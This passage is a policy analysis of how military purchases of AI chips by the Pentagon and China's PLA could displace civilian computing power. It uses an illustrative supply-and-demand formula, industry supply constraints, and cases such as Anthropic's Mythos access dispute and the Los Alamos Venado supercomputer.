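The PLA has trouble getting access to computing power, and China also has fewer of the best chips. In public tenders, Chinese military bodies and universities have sought restricted Nvidia chips a few at a time, enough for experiments but not for training a leading model. Larger purchases may have stayed secret. Even a PLA unit with priority at a state computing centre can use only the chips the centre has been able to buy.

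## Whether military demand takes computing power from civilian use

Military orders for chips reduce the supply for civilians only if manufacturers cannot raise production to match. A factory already running at full capacity has to make some customers wait or raise prices until some of them stop buying. In most cases, manufacturers can make some of the additional chips but not all of them.

### A formula for displacement

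An extra order pushes up the price, which gives manufacturers a reason to make more and leads some civilian buyers to buy less. Let *s* be the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1%, and *d* the percentage by which civilian demand falls. For a small extra purchase in a mainly civilian market,

share displaced = *d* / (*s* + *d*)

The table sets *d* at 0.8. All the values are illustrative.

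| How strongly supply responds | Price rise if the military buys an extra 1% of the market | Civilian chips displaced by ten military ones |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (*s* = 0) | 1.25% | 10 |
| Weakly (*s* = 0.2) | 1% | 8 |
| Strongly (*s* = 2) | 0.4% | About 3 |

Military demand can hurt civilian buyers even when displacement is low. If both *s* and *d* were 0.2, ten military chips would displace only five civilian ones, but the price would rise by 2.5%. Civilian buyers who did not cut back would pay more for the same number of chips.

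### What limits supply

How much supply responds to demand depends mostly on how long manufacturers have to expand production. Hardly any can do so within a few months, but most can within ten years.

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44% in October but kept its investment budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said demand still far exceeded supply. He could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, 2026). TSMC announced another plant for its 3-nanometre chips, but the plant will not reach volume production until the first half of 2028 (Wallstreetcn, *台积电法说会*).

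An AI processor also needs packaging, the step that joins it to its memory. TSMC said demand for its main packaging technology was strong and promised enough capacity, so packaging may be less of a constraint than the chips themselves.

Memory looks tighter. AI processors use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix, the second-largest memory maker, expects the shortage to last through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). One of its new plants, which will cost $13 billion, should start operating in 2030 (Root.cz, *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*, 2026). Samsung plans to raise its investment by 62% this year, to $63 billion, and still expects a worse shortage in 2027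 (Dir.bg, *Samsung предупреди за още по-тежък недостиг на памети през 2027 г*, 2026). Memory makers have responded to high prices by investing much more, but output will take years to rise.

Memory makers can quickly produce more for AI only by making less of something else. Samsung is moving production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, according to CNews's *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026), and memory for phones and laptops has become much more expensive. The company expects worldwide smartphone shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. Civilian demand for AI is driving most of this, but a military order for AI chips would add to it and could leave people in any country unable to buy a cheap phone.

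Memory makers gain when customers fear a shortage and sign long contracts, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) notes that the companies need to talk up their future profits. But they have also invested tens of billions of dollars in new plants, which they would be less likely to do if they expected demand to vanish.

Even buyers with enough chips need data centres with power to run them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* reports that American utilities face long waits for transformers and circuit breakers. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users (IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026)). *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports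 that Microsoft cut its 2026 investment plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

For the next two or three years, then, ten military chips will probably displace closer to eight civilian chips than to three. That could change sooner if civilian demand fell. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in during the third quarter of 2026, and SK Hynix's shares had lost about half their value since the middle of the year, partly because investors feared a slowdown in AI spending. If the technology companies cut their orders, manufacturers could supply the Pentagon without turning away other customers.

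### How large the military purchase would be

The Pentagon's $29.5 billion request for its AI Arsenal equals about 4% of the roughly $725 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. The percentage was about the same at the end of October, when their plans totaled between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald.

The comparison is rough for several reasons:

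- **The years differ.** The Pentagon's request is for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Bank of America expects the largest data centre companies to invest as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Against that figure, the request is about 2.5%.
- **The Pentagon may not get the money.** The four companies, by contrast, had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.
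- **The companies' plans cover more than AI.** Amazon's, for example, include warehouses, so the Pentagon's share of AI hardware alone would be larger. The roughly 590,000 chips that the whole request could buy equal up to 12% of the number that Pruet and colleagues think the United States already has.
- **Other buyers are missing.** Smaller American companies and foreign ones also compete for these chips, which would make the Pentagon's share smaller.

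If the request did amount to 4% of the market, the formula suggests that prices would rise by about 4% and civilian use would fall by about 3% when supply responds weakly. When supply responds strongly, prices would rise by about 1.5% and civilian use would fall by about 1%. Civilian compute would still grow, but a little more slowly.

The big technology companies probably take far more computing capacity from other civilian users than the Pentagon does. Their combined quarterly investment rose from $113 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $207 billion a year later, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). That $94 billion increase is more than three times the AI Arsenal request.

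### Who would lose first

The largest AI companies would probably lose the least, because they can outbid almost anyone and have reserved capacity years ahead. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will pay it about $3.1 billion a month, which is more per year than the cost of the whole AI Arsenal.

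Even Anthropic, which rents computing power from companies that sell competing models, warns in its share prospectus that these companies could favour their own products when they allocate capacity (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). A smaller company that rents its chips month by month has much less protection against losing capacity.

Long contracts shift the loss onto buyers who don't have them. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 chips, civilian buyers have fixed budgets, so a 1% price rise makes them buy about 1% less, and *s* is 0.2. If nobody has a contract, a military order for ten chips reduces every civilian buyer's use by about 0.8%. If contracts fix the price and quantity of 600 of the chips, close to the share of Samsung's capacity that its long-term agreements cover, the other buyers absorb the whole shortage and their use falls by about 1.7%, twice as much.

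Universities are among the civilian buyers most exposed to higher prices. A laboratory with a $300,000 grant can rent 100,000 chip-hours at $3 an hour, but only about 91,000 if the price rises to $3.30. A company may be able to charge its customers more, but a laboratory usually has to wait for its next grant, which may not come before a doctoral student graduates.

Public research programmes can protect researchers from high prices but not from a shortage of computing power. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot scheme that gives researchers computing time, part of which companies donate. A company short of chips would probably cut its donation before it cut service to paying customers. Officials decide who gets time on a government supercomputer, which has a fixed number of processors. In the short run *s* is therefore zero, and each hour of classified work on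 a busy machine displaces an hour of other work.

Safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems reliable and under control, takes place in universities, public institutes and AI companies, and its exposure to shortages of computing power differs among them. Academic safety researchers have the same budget problem as other academics, although they can run many useful experiments on small models. Inside a company, safety teams compete for chips with colleagues who build products. OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. Jan Leike, who jointly led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled for compute. No military buyer was involved in that case, but higher chip prices from any cause would make it harder for safety teams to compete, because their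 work seldom brings in revenue.

### Two cases that come close

There seems to be no well-documented case of a civilian user losing AI chips to a military buyer. Such cases could go unnoticed, because outsiders seldom see the Pentagon's priority orders and a university that finds prices too high cannot know who outbid it.

The closest case to a dispute over scarce computing power concerned Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws. In spring 2026 about 50 organisations had access to it, and the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 more. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, officials had security concerns and also feared that more users would limit the government's own access. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, was among those who thought Anthropic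 had less compute than its competitors. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes a similar account to Bloomberg.

Anthropic denied that there was a shortage. "Compute is not a constraint", a spokesperson said in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The company had a reason to say this because it wanted to add customers, but it also knew its own capacity better than the White House did. Officials might have objected on security grounds even if Anthropic had spare chips. By June the company had expanded access to 150 organisations anyway, so any displacement lasted a couple of months at most. The government users that the White House wanted to protect also included civilian agencies.

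The second case is Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 AI chips at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. It opened in April 2024, and its designers had hoped for breakthroughs in areas such as renewable energy and astrophysics, according to the Albuquerque Journal. In its first year, scientists used it to study materials, disease treatment and the resilience of the power grid. In 2025 the laboratory moved it to a classified network, where its uses include work on the ageing of plutonium in nuclear weapons and protection against biological threats (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

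Civilian scientists lost the use of this machine, but the laboratory had always intended to move it and planned to install another AI machine for basic science in 2026. Mark Chadwick, a senior official there, said in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) that the move "happened quickly because of the incredible pace of innovation in AI". If the move happened sooner than planned, the open research it cut short would count as displacement, probably on a small scale.

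### China's sharper trade-off

Export controls make supply in China respond less to price. A Chinese chipmaker cannot legally buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, at any price. American rules also restrict its access to high-bandwidth memory. Higher prices still increase supply somewhat, because they reward smugglers and encourage Chinese manufacturers to use older equipment more intensively.

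In the short run, the formula gives similar results for both countries because supply is tight everywhere. If *s* is 0.2 in the United States and 0.05 in China, ten military chips displace eight civilian chips in the United States and about nine in China. The difference should grow as new plants open outside China. If *s* rose to 2 in the United States by the early 2030s but only to 0.5 in China, ten military chips would displace about three civilian chips in the United States and six in China. These values of *s* are also illustrative.

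China also has fewer good chips to divide. If an armed force takes 100,000 chips, civilians keep 98% of a national stock of five million, but only 90% of a stock of one million. Chinese officials may therefore have to choose between supplying a military laboratory and supplying a company that could compete with OpenAI, while American officials could more easily supply both.

Chinese civilians can use computing power abroad, which the PLA mostly cannot. American rules ban direct sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies but do not prevent them from using such chips remotely, as LaC News24 notes. A company that loses capacity in China may be able to rent it in another country, but the PLA would be foolish to send secret work to a foreign data centre. Electricity is also less of a problem in China, which adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States does, so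 Chinese users can partly make up for weaker chips by running more of them.

The amount of computing power that China's military takes from civilian users is very uncertain. The PLA's public tenders for Nvidia chips are too small to affect civilian users much, but any secret purchases could be much larger. Beijing has also added to the scarcity by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip. Officials can direct state computing centres to serve particular users, so civilians may lose computing time without any change in price.

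### Military money and new capacity

Defenders of military purchases can argue that the purchases help pay for new factories. In the early 1960s, American missile and space programmes bought nearly all the integrated circuits the young industry made. These orders gave manufacturers a reason to improve their methods and lower their costs, which later benefited civilian buyers.

The precedent doesn't apply well to AI chips in 2026. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix already plan to invest more than $150 billion this year and have more customers than they can serve, so another customer gives them little extra reason to build. Expanding production takes time, equipment and mastery of difficult processes, none of which the Pentagon can provide by ordering more chips.

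Money spent on the inputs in shortest supply would help more. Part of the Defense Production Act lets the government pay for new production instead of putting its own orders ahead of others. In April 2026 President Trump authorized its use for grid equipment, and the Pentagon requested $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress had provided the year before, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Nearly all of that money depends on the same stalled reconciliation bill as the AI Arsenal. The Pentagon also plans an investment fund for energy systems and manufacturing capacity (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). A factory that makes transformers would help hospitals and universities as well as the armed forces, and would raise *s* in the formula.

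Private data centres on military land may add computing capacity that civilians can use, but they also need power and water, often from the same suppliers as nearby towns. Representative John Garamendi proposed amendments to the annual defence bill to slow such projects, and lawmakers want the Pentagon to brief Congress on the effects on local communities before construction starts (Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026)).

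### Shared machines and shared models

Armed forces need enough computing capacity for their busiest days, so much of it may sit idle the rest of the time. If the Pentagon bought ten chips and lent civilians the equivalent of five, its net purchase would be five, and displacement would fall from eight chips to four. Secrecy is the main obstacle to such lending, since clearing a classified machine for open use is slow and risky. In a shortage, civilian companies have little idle capacity to lend to the military.

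Military and civilian users can share models more easily than they can share computers. Most of the eight companies that agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks developed their products for civilian customers, so the armed forces need compute only to run and adapt the models.

A military can save a great deal of computing power by using a civilian model instead of training its own. Training a model on 10 trillion fragments of text would take as many operations as running it at the Pentagon's wartime rate for about 90 years. A military that trained its own version would waste most of those operations, unless it needed something the civilian model could not do. This is a reason to question the part of the AI infrastructure request that would pay for a central training site.

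Shared models also weaken international security. If a civilian model can move onto a classified network within weeks, a foreign planner has reason to count every large commercial data centre as a military reserve. American companies' investment of more than $700 billion could then alarm Beijing more than the Pentagon's $29.5 billion, even though the companies mainly want to sell subscriptions and cloud services. Buying separate military chips would take more computing power from civilians but would do little to reassure Beijing, because the commercial data centres would remain.

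### Priority in a crisis

When the military buys chips in peacetime, buyers and manufacturers have time to adjust. The price rises, the buyers who value chips least drop out, and manufacturers can plan new plants. In a crisis, officials can instead issue priority orders under the Defense Production Act, which require suppliers to fill military orders first. Supply cannot grow in a few weeks, so each chip the military takes early delays a chip for a civilian buyer.

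Price no longer decides which buyers go without chips, either. A hospital willing to pay three times the market price may have to wait because its order happened to be next, while a company making novelty videos keeps the chips it received the week before. Officials can also favour domestic customers over exports, so a foreign university might lose its place to an American one.

Crisis priority can still do less harm than an idle reserve if it is brief and rare. If the Pentagon bought 1,000 chips as a reserve and displaced 800 civilian ones for three years, civilians would lose 28,800 chip-months. Taking 1,000 chips from them for one month during a crisis would cause a loss of 1,000 chip-months. These figures understate the harm of taking chips in a crisis, because sudden loss does more harm than loss that people can plan for, and a hospital cannot postpone every use of its computers for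 a month. The military would also have to wait for delivery and install the chips on a secure network, perhaps during the fighting.

The Pentagon could partly avoid both drawbacks with a recall contract, paying cloud companies for the right to reclaim civilian computing capacity in an emergency. The contract could cover the cheap capacity that these companies already sell on the condition that they can take it back at short notice, which researchers use for work that can stop and restart. Civilians would have the chips in peacetime, and hospitals and other essential users could stay out of the scheme. The scheme would suit unclassified work, such as logistics and repairing software flaws, better than secret targeting, which needs secure buildings and equipment in place before a crisis begins.
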